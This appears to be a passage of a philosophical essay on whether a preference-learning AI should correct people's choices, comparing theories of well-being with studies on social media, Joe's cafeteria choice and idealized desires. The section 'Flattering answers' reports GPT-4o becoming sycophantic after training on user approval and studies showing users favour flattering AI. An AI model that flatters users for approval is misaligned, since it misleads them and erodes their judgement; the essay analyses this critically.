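For an objective-list theorist, a choice is a mistake if it loses more of the listed goods than it gains. A learner based on this theory would give each action a the score

Σ wₖ gₖ(a)

where gₖ(a) is how much of good k the action brings, and wₖ is the weight of that good. Data can help with the first quantity. A sleep tracker can show what late nights do to someone's rest, and a quiz can show what they learned from a documentary. But the designers have to supply the list and the weights. They could estimate weights from people's choices, but those would show how much people want each good, which on this theory may differ from how much it benefits them.

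In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) propose making human flourishing a technical target for AI. They describe RLHF and similar methods as neutral among value systems, and note that the preferences these methods learn may not match flourishing. In the research they cite, flourishing includes physical and mental health, life satisfaction, a sense of purpose, good character and close relationships. They do not propose how to weight these constituents, and they expect the constituents to vary with culture and circumstances.

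They also want users and communities to decide which goals a system pursues, because a system with hidden values could become paternalistic. A user might then remove close relationships from the list. On an objective-list theory, those relationships would still be good for the user, so a designer who accepted the change would respect the user's choice but reduce the user's well-being.

Hedonists and objective-list theorists avoid the difficulty that Armstrong and Mindermann identified, since they do not need the planner to determine what is good for a person. Once they have a measure of the good, they can find where people's choices fall short of it. But the shortfalls will include deliberate sacrifices. Someone who gives their sandwich to a starving stranger may lose pleasure without being careless or confused, so a learner that classified this as an error of reasoning would be wrong about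 the person's psychology.

### Three nights, three theories

Suppose the viewer can go to sleep at eleven, watch comedy until one, or watch history lectures until one. The comedy brings pleasure worth 4, and the lectures bring pleasure worth 1. If the viewer has work the next day, tiredness from staying up subtracts 6. If not, the viewer sleeps late and loses nothing.

The objective list in this example contains only health (weight 2) and knowledge (weight 1). A short night loses one unit of health, and an evening of lectures adds one unit of knowledge. The strengths of the viewer's informed desires are stipulated. Each cell of the table gives the best option, then the scores for sleep, comedy and lectures, in that order. Scores can be compared only within a cell.

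| Night | Hedonism | Informed-desire theory | Objective-list theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work the next day | Sleep (0, −2, −5) | Sleep (3, 1, 0) | Sleep (0, −2, −1) |
| Work the next day, but a favourite comedian is giving a farewell show | Sleep (0, −2, −5) | Comedy (2, 4, 0) | Sleep (0, −2, −1) |
| A day off, but the viewer has resolved to go to bed at eleven all month | Comedy (0, 4, 1) | Sleep (3, 2, 1) | Lectures (0, 0, 1) |

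On the first night, all three theories imply that the viewer should sleep, so an assistant could recommend it without its designers choosing a theory. On the second, the viewer knows how tired they will be and wants to see the show anyway. A hedonist would still call staying up a mistake, but an informed-desire theorist would say the viewer would be mistaken to miss the show.

On the third night, each theory favours a different option. The viewer understands that comedy would be more fun and that one late night would do no harm, but wants to keep the resolution for its own sake. Only the informed-desire theory implies that an assistant would do what is best for the viewer by switching off the screen at eleven.

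Which option is better on an objective-list theory depends on the list, and many list theorists include pleasure. If pleasure has weight w, comedy scores 4w on the third night and lectures score 1 + w, so comedy scores higher whenever w is more than one third. We can't tell from the viewer's record whether w should be 0.2 or 0.5.

### What people choose and what they think would make them happier

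How often the theories disagree in practice depends partly on how often people choose something other than what would make them happiest. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) asked 2,699 people about hypothetical choices, such as between a job paying $80,000 with 7.5 hours of sleep a night and one paying $140,000 with six. People said which option they would choose and which they thought would give them a happier life, though some versions of the second question used a different measure of happiness or satisfaction. The respondents were patients in a Denver waiting room, a representative sample of American adults, and Cornell students.

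The two answers favoured the same option 83% of the time. The table shows four of the choices the Cornell students faced, and leaves out students who expected to be equally happy either way.

| Choice | Same option for both questions | Most common disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| An apple or an orange | 95% | 3% expected to be happier with the apple but would choose the orange |
| Socialising or sleep | 77% | 17% expected to be happier with sleep but would choose to socialise |
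| More sleep or more income | 75% | 23% expected to be happier with more sleep but would choose the income |
| Following an interest or a practical career | 62% | 35% expected to be happier following the interest but would choose the career |

The disagreements mostly go in one direction, so careless answers are unlikely to explain all of them. But asking the same people both questions may have exaggerated the gap. The share favouring an option differed between the questions by 10.8 percentage points on average when the same people answered both, and by 7.4 points when different people answered each.

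Benjamin and colleagues also asked the students how each choice would affect eleven other aspects of their lives. Expected happiness explained 38% of the variation in choices, and adding the other aspects raised this to 41%. After happiness, the best predictors were a sense of purpose, control over one's life, the happiness of one's family, and social status.

If the students' expectations were correct, a hedonist would say that those who chose the option they expected to make them less happy were mistaken. But expectations are often wrong. In two experiments that Kahneman and colleagues describe, people could not predict how their liking for ice cream, yogurt or music would change over a week. Some of the students who chose the option they expected to make them happier may therefore have been mistaken too.

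An informed-desire theorist could accept a student's choice of the practical career as long as the student understood what it would be like and still wanted it. An objective-list theorist's judgment might depend on the student's reason for the choice, because many lists include a sense of purpose but most leave out social status. The three theorists could therefore agree on every number in the study and still disagree about which students had made a mistake.

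### Leaving Facebook and Instagram

These were hypothetical choices and predicted feelings, but experiments on social media provide evidence about real choices and how people feel afterwards. Many people already suspect a gap between what they choose and how it makes them feel. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) report in *Digital addiction* that many people spend more time on social media than they would prefer, and that social media and smartphone use are among the activities most often associated with self-control problems.

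Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2019), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, asked 2,743 Facebook users how much they would have to be paid to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. They then paid a randomly chosen group of those who would accept less than $102 to deactivate. Leaving Facebook freed about an hour a day, and people spent more time with friends and family and watched more television alone. An index of their well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations, but their knowledge of the news fell by 0.19. About 80% agreed that leaving had been good for them.

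Even so, most people wanted substantial payment to leave Facebook. The median price for four weeks away was $100, after weighting the sample to match American Facebook users. Spending four weeks without Facebook lowered the price people asked for the next four by at most 14%.

Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, ran a much larger experiment before the 2020 US election, with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. They paid 27% of participants to leave the platform for six weeks and the rest to leave for only the first week. The longer break improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook users and 0.041 for Instagram users, though the Instagram result was not statistically significant after correction for the number of outcomes tested. The Facebook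 effect is small enough that, if scores follow a bell curve, a random person from the six-week group would report a better emotional state than a random person from the one-week group about 52% of the time.

Smaller trials have found larger effects. May, Malouff and Meynadier (2025), in *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms*, combined ten randomised trials with 1,491 participants and estimated an improvement in depressive symptoms of 0.25 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 0.10 to 0.41. The trials' results varied considerably. The effects in the 2025 experiment may have been small partly because people who left Instagram spent all the time they saved on other smartphone apps, so the experiment compared Instagram with other apps rather than with an evening with friends.

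A hedonist would take these results as evidence that many people use social media more than is good for them. But the evidence is weaker on the measure closest to instant utility. In the 2019 experiment, Allcott and colleagues also texted people every day to ask how they felt, and the improvement in those answers was not statistically significant.

The results are harder for an informed-desire theorist to interpret. People who had just spent four weeks without Facebook knew what life without it was like and still asked for a large payment to stay away, which suggests that their wish to return was reasonably well informed. But most of them also said that leaving was good for them, and they used the Facebook app about 22% less several weeks later. The theorist has to decide whether the price or the later judgement is better evidence of what these people want. Allcott and colleagues also say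 it is unclear whether survey answers or prices should have priority as measures of welfare.

The price people put on a platform depends on how they are asked. *Social media, wasting time, and product traps* (Sunstein, 2026) reports that people would pay far less to use a platform than they would demand to stop using it. Sunstein concludes that many people use social media because others do, and would be better off if everyone used it less. Someone might sensibly want to stay on Instagram while all their friends are there and also want everyone to leave together. A learner that observed only individual choices would infer only the first preference.

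An objective-list theorist has to weigh the loss of knowledge against the gains. If pleasure and knowledge were the only goods on the list and could be compared in standard deviations, leaving Facebook would be good for people only if pleasure had more than about twice the weight of knowledge (0.19 / 0.09 ≈ 2.1). Adding friendship to the list would make leaving look better, since people who left spent more time with their friends.

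All these experiments also leave out effects that would matter on any of the theories. Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, points out that they typically measure what happens when one person quits for a few weeks while their peers keep using social media. Critics of social media are concerned with the effects of a whole generation joining and staying for years. A teenager who has developed a habit of comparing herself with others over years of heavy use may not lose it in three weeks. Friends' use may also affect a teenager who never joins.

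### Flattering answers

AI systems trained on user approval raise the same question more directly, because the approval changes how the system behaves. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and then withdrew it because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI later explained that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial on their own, might together have made the model more sycophantic. The company also tests new models on small groups of users, but it judges the results partly by the same ratings, along with side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. A model that people like for its flattery could do well on all three.

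Experiments suggest that many people like sycophantic AI. In one study from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI system, then picked the one they would most like to keep talking to. They chose the sycophantic system 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say their chosen system gave the most useful advice.

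*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that people trusted a sycophantic model more, even though talking to it worsened their judgement. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) describes earlier research in which sycophantic help misled people trying to solve problems. It also cautions that what people say they want from an AI system may differ from what they prefer when they use one, so asking users whether they want honest answers may not predict which answers they will reward.

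A hedonist would count the pleasure of feeling understood in favour of the flattering system. They would also have to count later effects, such as conversations with other people becoming less satisfying, the effect named in the title of the 2026 study. For a hedonist, choosing flattery is a mistake only if such losses outweigh the pleasure it brings.

On the informed-desire theory, whether a user has made a mistake depends largely on what they want. Someone who wants sound advice and gives a thumbs-up to a flattering falsehood has made a mistake, because they would not have approved of it if they had known it was false. But the people in the 2026 study had tried all three systems before they chose, and if some of them wanted company more than advice, they may have got what they wanted. An objective-list theorist who values knowledge and close relationships could still say that the choice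 was bad for them.

OpenAI's planned remedy does not satisfy all three theories equally well. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weigh long-term user satisfaction heavily. That should help with flattery that people come to regret, but not with the case of someone who stays satisfied for years with an assistant that calls their weak business plan brilliant. An objective-list theorist would count that person's false beliefs as a loss, whereas a hedonist might see nothing wrong if the plan never failed.

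These findings cannot show which theory is true, because a supporter of any of them can accept all the measurements. A hedonist can treat a gap between choice and happiness as a measure of how often people make mistakes, while a desire theorist can treat it as evidence that people want things other than happiness. Better data would not resolve this disagreement. Suppose researchers recorded the late-night viewer's mood every minute for a year and showed the viewer that early nights led to happier days. If the viewer understood the record and still preferred to stay up, the hedonist would call that a mistake and the informed-desire theorist would not. The objective-list theorist's judgment would depend on whether what the viewer watched provided any of the goods on the list.

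## The case that there are no corrected preferences to find

An informed-desire theorist who asks whether the late-night viewer made a mistake assumes that there is something the viewer would want with better information and reasoning. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that often no such preference exists. They criticise behavioural welfare economics, which tries to judge how well off people are even when their choices are inconsistent. Writers in this field, including Sunstein and Thaler, treat the inconsistencies as mistakes and try to reconstruct the preferences behind them. If Infante and colleagues are right, a preference learner that corrects such mistakes constructs the preferences it is meant to discover.

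The critique concerns choices that depend on something that seems not to matter. In one experiment, researchers gave some students a coffee mug and asked what price they would sell it back for, and the median was $7.12. Other students chose between a mug and various sums of money, and their median value for the mug was $3.12. Both groups could leave with either a mug or cash, and already owning the mug is hardly a good reason to value it at more than twice as much. But the experiment does not show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

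Some corrections avoid this problem. Energy suppliers sell the same product under different tariffs, and customers often fail to pick the cheapest one. Infante and colleagues accept that one can reasonably call this a mistake, because the tariffs can be ranked by final price however a customer perceives them. Ron's two medicines can also be ranked, by the chance of recovery, but there is no comparable way to rank a mug against five dollars.

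### Joe at the cafeteria counter

Infante and colleagues adapt their main example from Sunstein and Thaler's discussion of a cafeteria. Joe takes cream cake or fruit, whichever is more prominent on the counter, and would even pay slightly more for it. The cafeteria's director wants to arrange the food to best satisfy Joe's preferences, corrected for mistakes. By Sunstein and Thaler's standard, she has to work out what Joe would choose with perfect information, reasoning and willpower.

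SuperReasoner is an imaginary person who has all these advantages but otherwise shares Joe's tastes and feelings. He knows exactly how much the fruit would improve his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. If some calculation determined how much health a given pleasure is worth, he could do it. But Infante and colleagues know of no argument, in economics or in the theory of rational choice, that such a calculation must exist.

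Suppose there isn't one, and SuperReasoner's reasoning leaves the question open. He still feels Joe's inclination towards the more prominent item. He can act on it without believing that a cake becomes better when it moves to the front of the counter. He is only picking between two options his reasoning has not ranked, which breaks no principle of sound reasoning. His choices can therefore vary with the display just as Joe's do, and the director has learned nothing about how to arrange the food.

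If a fully rational person must have a preference between any two options, SuperReasoner would have to form the missing preference, arbitrarily if necessary. But the director would have no way of knowing which preference he would form, and it would be a stretch to call it Joe's.

Infante and colleagues' argument about Joe goes further than Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, which showed that a learner cannot identify the right reward function from behaviour alone. If the argument is correct, there is no right reward function for Joe's choice between cake and fruit, so examining his mind would not reveal one either.

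They conclude that behavioural welfare economics treats people as if each had an inner rational agent with consistent preferences, trapped in a psychological shell that distorts what it does. Psychologists do distinguish a fast, automatic System 1 from a slow, reflective System 2, but this gives no reason to expect System 2 to act as the inner agent and produce a complete and consistent set of preferences by itself. The automatic processes evolved earlier, and the reflective ones seem to support them when the automatic ones run into difficulty.

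### Correcting a patient's attitude to risk

Some economists correct preferences much as a preference learner does. Infante and colleagues discuss a proposal by Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker for a physician who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. The physician has the patient's answers to a survey about risky choices, but the answers are inconsistent. Under the proposal, the physician would fit a model that includes the patient's biases, then remove the biases and use what remains to choose the treatment.

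Infante and colleagues test the method on a well-known puzzle, the Allais paradox. Many people prefer gamble 1 to gamble 2 and gamble 4 to gamble 3:

| Gamble | Chance of $2,500,000 | Chance of $500,000 | Chance of nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| 2 | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| 3 | 0 | 11% | 89% |
| 4 | 10% | 0 | 90% |

In expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk, the value of a gamble is the sum of each prize's value multiplied by its probability. Moving from gamble 1 to gamble 2 trades an 11% chance of the smaller prize for a 10% chance of the larger one, and so does moving from 3 to 4. A consistent person therefore chooses either 1 and 3 or 2 and 4.

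In the fitted model, people make the usual choices because they replace probabilities with decision weights. Suppose the smaller prize is worth 1 and the larger one 1.3, and that chances of 10%, 11% and 99% get weights of 0.19, 0.20 and 0.91. Gamble 2 is then worth 0.91 for the 99% chance of winning at least the smaller prize, plus 0.19 × 0.3 for the 10% chance of the extra value. The total is about 0.97, which is less than the 1 from gamble 1. Gamble 4 is worth 0.19 × 1.3, or about 0.25, which is more than the 0.20 from gamble 3. When the physician restores the true probabilities, gamble 2 is worth 0.89 + 0.13 = 1.02, which is more than gamble 1. On these invented numbers, the correction favors giving up a certain half a million dollars for gamble 2.

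Infante and colleagues ask where the patient's error was. The survey stated the probabilities, and a patient who had just read that an outcome had a 1% chance would presumably repeat that figure if asked. The patient chose as if they had false beliefs about the probabilities, but this does not show that they had any.

Leonard Savage, a statistician who developed a leading version of expected utility theory, made the usual choices when he first saw the puzzle. He then redescribed the gambles as draws from the same hundred lottery tickets, decided he still wanted the safer option, and switched from gamble 4 to gamble 3. He felt he had corrected an error. If his answers had fitted the numbers above, the physician's method would have changed his other choice instead. Each result is internally consistent, and Infante and colleagues see no reason to think that Savage's sequence of reflections led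 to the only correct one.

### Replies that do without an inner agent

Hausman, who had endorsed purifying preferences in his 2012 book, replied that one can correct Joe's choice without assuming an inner agent. If Joe generally cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges, Hausman takes this as evidence that health and appearance matter more to him than the pleasure of sweets, which supports attributing to him a preference for fruit.

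Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden answered Hausman in *‘On the Econ within’* (2016). "Econ" is Sunstein and Thaler's name for an imaginary person who always chooses well. By an inner agent they mean only an assumed capacity to reason without error to judgements that don't vary with context. They think Hausman's example still relies on this assumption, and they add detail to show why. Their Joe also cares about small pleasures, and he values spontaneity as well as keeping resolutions. When he isn't hungry and sees his waistline in the mirror, he regrets the cake. But if he had arrived at the counter with too little money for cake, he would have regretted having to eat fruit. Asking Joe which of these occasions reflects his true self may not help, because his answer could depend on where he is when he gives it.

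The late-night viewer's judgements also vary with the occasion. Whether Hausman's argument works depends on how divided the person is. If the viewer endorsed early nights at breakfast, at work and halfway through a video, and wavered only in the seconds before the next one started, it would be reasonable to say they wanted to sleep. Infante and colleagues stipulate that Joe is more evenly divided than that. How many real people resemble him is an empirical question that can't be settled from either example.

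Hausman has since moved closer to the critics. In *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, he argues that Thaler and Sunstein cannot consistently use purified preferences as the standard of correctness, given the finding that people have no stable ranking of their options. He can accept this conclusion because he regards preferences only as evidence of what is good for people.

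Others avoid positing an inner agent by defining rationality differently. A preference is procedurally rational if the person reached it by reasoning well, and structurally rational if it fits with the person's other attitudes, however it arose. The philosopher Lukas Beck defends correction in the structural sense, as Thoma (2026) notes in *The precision fallacy*. On this view, Joe's corrected preferences are those he would have if his attitudes fitted together but stayed as close as possible to his actual ones, which involves no claim about a hidden process in his mind.

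There can be more than one way to make someone's attitudes consistent. Suppose Joe intends to stay healthy and believes that this requires choosing fruit, but intends to buy cake. He could give up either the cake or the goal of staying healthy, and each would change a single intention. Beck breaks such ties by appealing to further reasons, for instance that health is generally good for people. Someone who treats preferences as evidence of well-being can appeal to such reasons, but an informed-desire theorist cannot, because on that theory health is good in itself for Joe only if his informed desires include it.

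Fumagalli defends the informed-desire theory itself. Critics of the theory argue that there is no good evidence that informed preferences already exist in people's minds, and that if they are only hypothetical, it is unclear why they should bear on the actual person's good. Fumagalli replies that a theorist can state the conditions an informed preference must meet, such as accurate information and transitivity, without assuming that any particular mental process produced it. Researchers can then look for preferences that meet these conditions, for example by asking factual questions to test whether someone understands the options, or by tracking eye movements to see whether the person looked at all of them. Experiments also suggest that people are willing to revise intransitive choices once they notice the intransitivity.

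When a person's valuation varies with the framing, Fumagalli allows a range of informed preferences. If the two medians in the mug experiment were one person's valuations, the range might run from $3.12 to $7.12. An assistant acting for that person could sell the mug for $8 and refuse an offer of $2. Allowing a range answers the objection that the theory depends on a hidden agent, but it doesn't settle whether the assistant should accept $5.

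### Three flats and two consistent rankings

Thoma explains why such gaps may remain even if people ought to close them. Thoma grants that expected utility theory is correct and that rational people have a precise preference between any two options. Many economists infer from this that they can measure everyone's welfare precisely, an inference Thoma calls the precision fallacy. Reason may require someone to make a vague preference precise without determining which precise preference they should form.

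One source of vagueness is the words in which people frame their desires. Someone may want a tasteful flat, although replacing one ornate door handle never seems to turn a tacky flat into a tasteful one. Another source is the weighing of different desires. Thoma describes a person choosing between three flats, which one can score from 0 to 2 on each attribute:

| Flat | Size | Short commute | Closeness to nature |
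|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| D | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| E | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The person compares two flats at a time and prefers the one that is better in more respects. They therefore prefer D to C, E to D, and C to E, which is a cycle. To become consistent, they could give each attribute a fixed weight. Here are two ways to do it, with invented weights:

| Weights for size, commute and nature | C | D | E | Ranking | Preference given up |
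|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 2 | 7 | 11 | 12 | E, D, C | C over E |
| 2, 5, 3 | 11 | 12 | 7 | D, C, E | E over D |

Each ranking keeps two of the three original preferences. Suppose the person has never decided how much commuting a larger flat is worth, and nothing else they want favours either set of weights. Both rankings then represent what the person wants equally well, although E comes first in one and last in the other. Weights of 3, 2 and 5 would put C first. There may be no fact about which flat is best for the person before they settle on a ranking.

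Giving all three flats the same reward in the Bradley–Terry model would avoid the choice. But Thoma points out that indifference is a precise attitude. If the person were indifferent between C and D, a flat like D but slightly larger would have to be better than C. Someone who has not worked out how to trade size against nature may be no more ready to choose the larger flat over C than to choose D over C.

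Thoma identifies two dangers in ignoring this. An economist may intervene when nobody is acting against their own interests, for instance if a person switches between two flats at no cost. And whoever makes the preferences precise may do so according to their own values. Thoma suspects this happens when writers on nudging assume that people really prefer the healthier snack.

One could ask people to settle their preferences. Thoma says this would be impractical in large-scale policy and would make the purification model unnecessary. It is easier for an assistant to ask a single user, who could decide that commuting matters most. But Thoma thinks one could still argue that the user's welfare is indeterminate if they have only picked a rule for convenience and their desires remain vague.

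### Learning the values behind preferences

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that people construct preferences from their values and reasons, and that a learner should model how they do it. In its three-stage model, a person first evaluates the options separately by each value that matters to them, such as health or enjoyment. They then weigh these evaluations against each other in a way that depends on the context, which produces a ranking with gaps wherever they cannot compare the options. Finally, they choose on the basis of that ranking.

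In one of the paper's examples, someone must choose between staying in a democratic country, where they face a severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. They may have no preference between the two options and still not regard them as equally good. A single reward function cannot represent this, but a learner could store a separate score for each value, or a range of scores for each option. The paper accepts a single reward function for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people usually know how to trade quality against cost. For a general assistant, it warns that a system with a complete ranking might steer people towards a career before they have formed a preference about it.

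This model describes Joe better than a single reward function does. It can represent that fruit is better for his health, that he would enjoy cake more, and that the display affects how he weighs the two. But it doesn't determine which weighing is correct, and the learner has to infer more from the same choices. The paper acknowledges that decisions alone may reveal too little about people's values, and suggests using what language models have learned about evaluative concepts from text. It treats informed preferences as only a partial solution, because people also change what they value without becoming better informed, for example by adopting a new way of life.

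*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) likewise recommends treating values as something people construct in particular social and cultural settings. It also reports that many of the preference datasets used to train language models consist largely of nonsensical conversations in which raters choose the less absurd of two answers. A rater with no preference between the two still has to pick one, and a reward model is then trained on that pick as if it showed a preference.

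### Hidden preferences, the theory and its use

The critique succeeds against the general claim that a complete and stable ranking lies behind every inconsistent set of choices. The SuperReasoner example shows that even perfect reasoning need not produce one. But some people may still have a settled preference that their behaviour fails to reflect. Infante and colleagues themselves allow that a model with two competing systems may reasonably describe drug users who repeatedly try to quit and fail.

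The informed-desire theory can still be true if it doesn't require an answer in every case. If Joe's informed desires don't rank cake and fruit, the theory implies that neither is better for him and that neither choice is a mistake. A hedonist might still be able to rank them by how much pleasure each would give him. A theory that ties a person's good to their desires should perhaps be as indefinite as those desires, though some people will count the missing ranking against it. Missing rankings are a bigger problem for the ideal-desire theory if its supporters hope that unlimited information and reasoning would always produce a single ranking.

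A learner that assigns one number to every outcome will rank cake and fruit anyway. Infante and colleagues call this regularisation, and compare it to mapping unemployment with a model in which every job seeker has one home. Some people have two homes and others have none. The economist has to assign these people an address, but nobody thinks this reveals where they really live. A physician who must act on a patient's inconsistent answers may have good reason to do something similar, as long as the physician does not describe the result as what the patient really wanted. Sugden would rather assess policies by people's opportunities to choose, whether or not their preferences are consistent.

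Regularisation also limits the argument that correcting mistakes amounts to applying an informed-desire theory. The argument's second premise was that the learner compares a person's choice with what they would choose if they were informed and consistent. There is a fact about what Ron would choose under those conditions but none about what Joe would choose, so a learner that marks Joe's choice of the cake as a mistake is applying its designers' ranking, which they cannot justify by appeal to his informed desires. They could instead build a learner that keeps every reward function that fits what the person wants and overrides a choice only when it is a mistake under all of them. That learner would correct Ron's request and let Joe eat the cake.

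## Why a person's desires should be corrected at all

A learner can correct Ron's request for the wrong medicine because there is a fact about what he would choose if he knew which one worked. But that fact does not explain why the choice he would make matters more than the one he made. Hedonists and objective-list theorists can say that informed people are more likely to choose what is good for them. Desire theorists cannot easily say this, because they hold that people's desires make things good for them.

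### Checking a watch

Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, turned this difficulty into a general objection. To idealize is to count the responses a person would have under better conditions instead of their actual ones. The reason for doing so is usually obvious. People look at a colour in good light because that helps them see what colour it is, and they keep the battery in a watch charged so that it shows the right time. But if the time were simply whatever the watch showed, the watch could never be wrong, and nobody would have this reason to charge the battery.

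An informed-desire theorist seems to have the same problem explaining why desires should be corrected. If desires make things good for people, there is no independent good for informed desires to track. If there is an independent good, informed desires may be a better guide to it, but they are then only evidence of what is good for people, and the theorist has given up the desire theory.

Enoch considers other reasons to idealize, one of which is that the informed-desire theory gives more plausible verdicts. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives the example of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible and the marriage would be unhappy. Counting her informed desires avoids the conclusion that marrying him would be good for her. Enoch replies that one could construct many theories that fit our verdicts, so a theory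 needs something else in its favour.

Another possible reason is that people idealize in everyday life. When they are unsure whether something would be good for them, they try to imagine it more fully. Enoch thinks the best explanation of this habit is that people believe, rightly or wrongly, that they are finding out about something independent of their desires. He makes an exception for theorists who openly propose to revise the ordinary idea of a person's good. A company could do this by stipulating that "good for the user" means "what an informed user would want", but it would still have to explain why its users should care about that.

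### Labels from tired and misled raters

Suppose a company pays raters to compare thorough answers with short ones. It gives less weight to labels from the end of a ten-hour shift, and to labels from raters who misjudged what an answer contained because it sounded confident. If the company says these labels are less accurate, it has to say what they are inaccurate about.

That is easy when, for example, the task is to pick the answer with fewer factual errors. The labels then track facts about the answers, so the company needs no theory of well-being.

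It might also mean accuracy about what the rater wants. A tired person can misread a sentence or press the wrong key, so a single label can misreport a want the rater already had. Lowering β for tired raters expresses this idea, and the company can partly test it. Suppose a rater picks the thorough answer 88% of the time when fresh, which means a reward gap of 2 if β is 1. If tiredness halves β, the same rater will pick it 73% of the time. No positive β can bring the figure below 50%. So if the tired rater picks the *short* answer 73% of the time, random error alone can't explain it. The rater may be habitually choosing whatever is quicker to read, or may want something different when tired.

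In the second case, the company needs another reason to prefer the fresh labels. Some of its users will also be tired when they read the answers, so the labels from the end of the shift may be a better guide to what those users want. The company could say that it is paying for considered judgements, which is a fair reason to reject careless work but has nothing to do with what is good for anyone.

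### Wanting something as it really is

Sobel argues that Enoch overlooked the best reason for idealizing. A desire theorist can agree that information helps people track what each option would be like, because that is not the same as tracking their good. People's desires then determine which option is better for them.

Sobel compares correcting a person's desires to carefully testing which flavour of ice cream someone likes best. The testers might have the person cleanse their palate between flavours, make sure they are equally hungry each time, and vary the order in case a trace of toothpaste spoils the first taste. They might also run the test double-blind, with nobody hoping for a particular result. These precautions make sense even though which flavour is the person's favourite depends on what they like.

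A developer could follow this example by weighting labels according to the conditions in which raters gave them, such as how long they had worked or whether they had seen an answer's sources. Unlike the weights that Horter and colleagues used, these would not depend on which answer a rater picked. Weighting labels by the answer is reasonable for the Linda problem, but it would be harder to justify for finding out what people want, because the developer's own view of the right answer would affect the weights.

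Sobel argues that desires based on an accurate picture of their objects should have priority because other desires are, in a sense, not really for their objects. The woman wants to marry her sweetheart as she imagines him. Sobel accepts that she wants to marry him in the ordinary sense, but points out that people often say they did not "really" want something once they learn what it was like. If getting what we want is good for us, it makes sense to count the desires that respond to the thing as it is.

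This reason applies to the misled raters, who approved of an answer they took to be something else. The economist Douglas Bernheim has a similar test. According to Fumagalli, he counts a choice as a mistake only if the person's view of the options conflicts with the information available to them and they would have chosen differently without that error. By either test, a tired rater who knows exactly what both answers contain and prefers the short one has not made a mistake.

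The late-night viewer is harder to classify. Sobel borrows the idea of a perfect forecast, "emotional as well as intellectual", from the philosopher Henry Sidgwick. At eleven o'clock the viewer may know that they will be tired tomorrow without feeling how unpleasant it will be. In the afternoon, though, they may fail to feel how much they would enjoy the next video. A perfect forecast would correct both errors, and it could favour either choice.

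Sobel acknowledges that ice cream is a matter of taste, and that it is more contentious to say desires settle other kinds of value. Some critics don't accept that desires settle even the value of ice cream. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, these critics say the reason to choose chocolate over vanilla is that one would enjoy it more. If they are right, the tasting test is a way of predicting pleasure, and a hedonist could justify every precaution in it.

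Perfect forecasts may also be impossible. Sobel argued in 1994 that someone who has had many kisses can no longer experience another as someone who had never kissed anyone would. This is mainly a problem for the ideal-desire theory, because choosing between two medicines takes much less information than the theory's comparison of every life one could lead.

A more general difficulty is that accurate information can change a desire in ways that seem irrelevant to a person's good. A patient who watches a film of the operation they need may be so disgusted that they no longer want it. Their picture of the operation is now more accurate, so Sobel's reason seems to favour the refusal, but few people would think the operation had stopped being good for them. A defender could say that the disgust makes the patient's picture of the whole outcome less accurate, by drawing attention away from the years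 of better health. The defender then needs a way to tell a vivid picture from a distorted one that doesn't depend on which choice the picture leads to.

### Who has to justify what

Enoch also claims that desire theorists start with a reason to count actual desires, so only those who idealize desires have to explain why they do so. Part of the appeal of desire theories is the idea that a person's good should not be alien to that person. Enoch takes this to mean the person as they are, not a better-informed version of them.

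Sobel replies that people rarely feel alienated from something good merely because they did not know they would like it. If someone would love butter pecan ice cream on tasting it, it already suits them. Visitors to a town ask residents where to eat, and it would be strange to refuse the advice for fear of acquiring alien desires. But people can feel alienated from desires they actually have, as a smoker may from a craving. Enoch was not persuaded and continued the argument in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

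Sobel's reply shows that informed desires can be a person's own, which is enough to give them the same standing as actual ones, but not that they should take priority when the two conflict. The visitor who asks for advice has chosen to be influenced by it, whereas a learner may act on a prediction of someone's informed desires when that person has made no such choice.

Enoch raises the same challenge against theories that count only some actual desires, such as Donald Hubin's, which privileges intrinsic ones. He asks why the others should not count. This question seems easier to answer, because Ron loses nothing he cares about if he gets the medicine that works. Correcting mistakes about means, as Heathwood's actual-desire theory allows, therefore requires neither idealizing Ron's desires nor appealing to a good independent of them.

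### Finding out what someone values, or waiting to see

The philosopher Dale Dorsey thinks that both critics and defenders of idealization have overlooked the very different roles it can play in a theory. Most desire theorists use it to replace a person's values with those of an idealized self, while Dorsey uses it to establish what the person values. On his account, something is good for a person because they value it, and valuing something means believing that it is good for oneself. An exhausted person's answers may not express those beliefs, which is a reason to ask again after the person has rested.

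This makes the comparison with a watch apt again, because an answer can be wrong about what a person values even if things are good for them only because they value them. A developer who treats labels as noisy reports of what raters want can say the same. But this reason supports only modest corrections. A learner that predicts what someone would value after a course on opera is no longer estimating what they value now. And Joe may have no settled view for it to estimate, since he weighs health against spontaneity differently from one occasion to the next. It is also odd to think that believing something is good for you makes it so, since people usually think such beliefs could be wrong.

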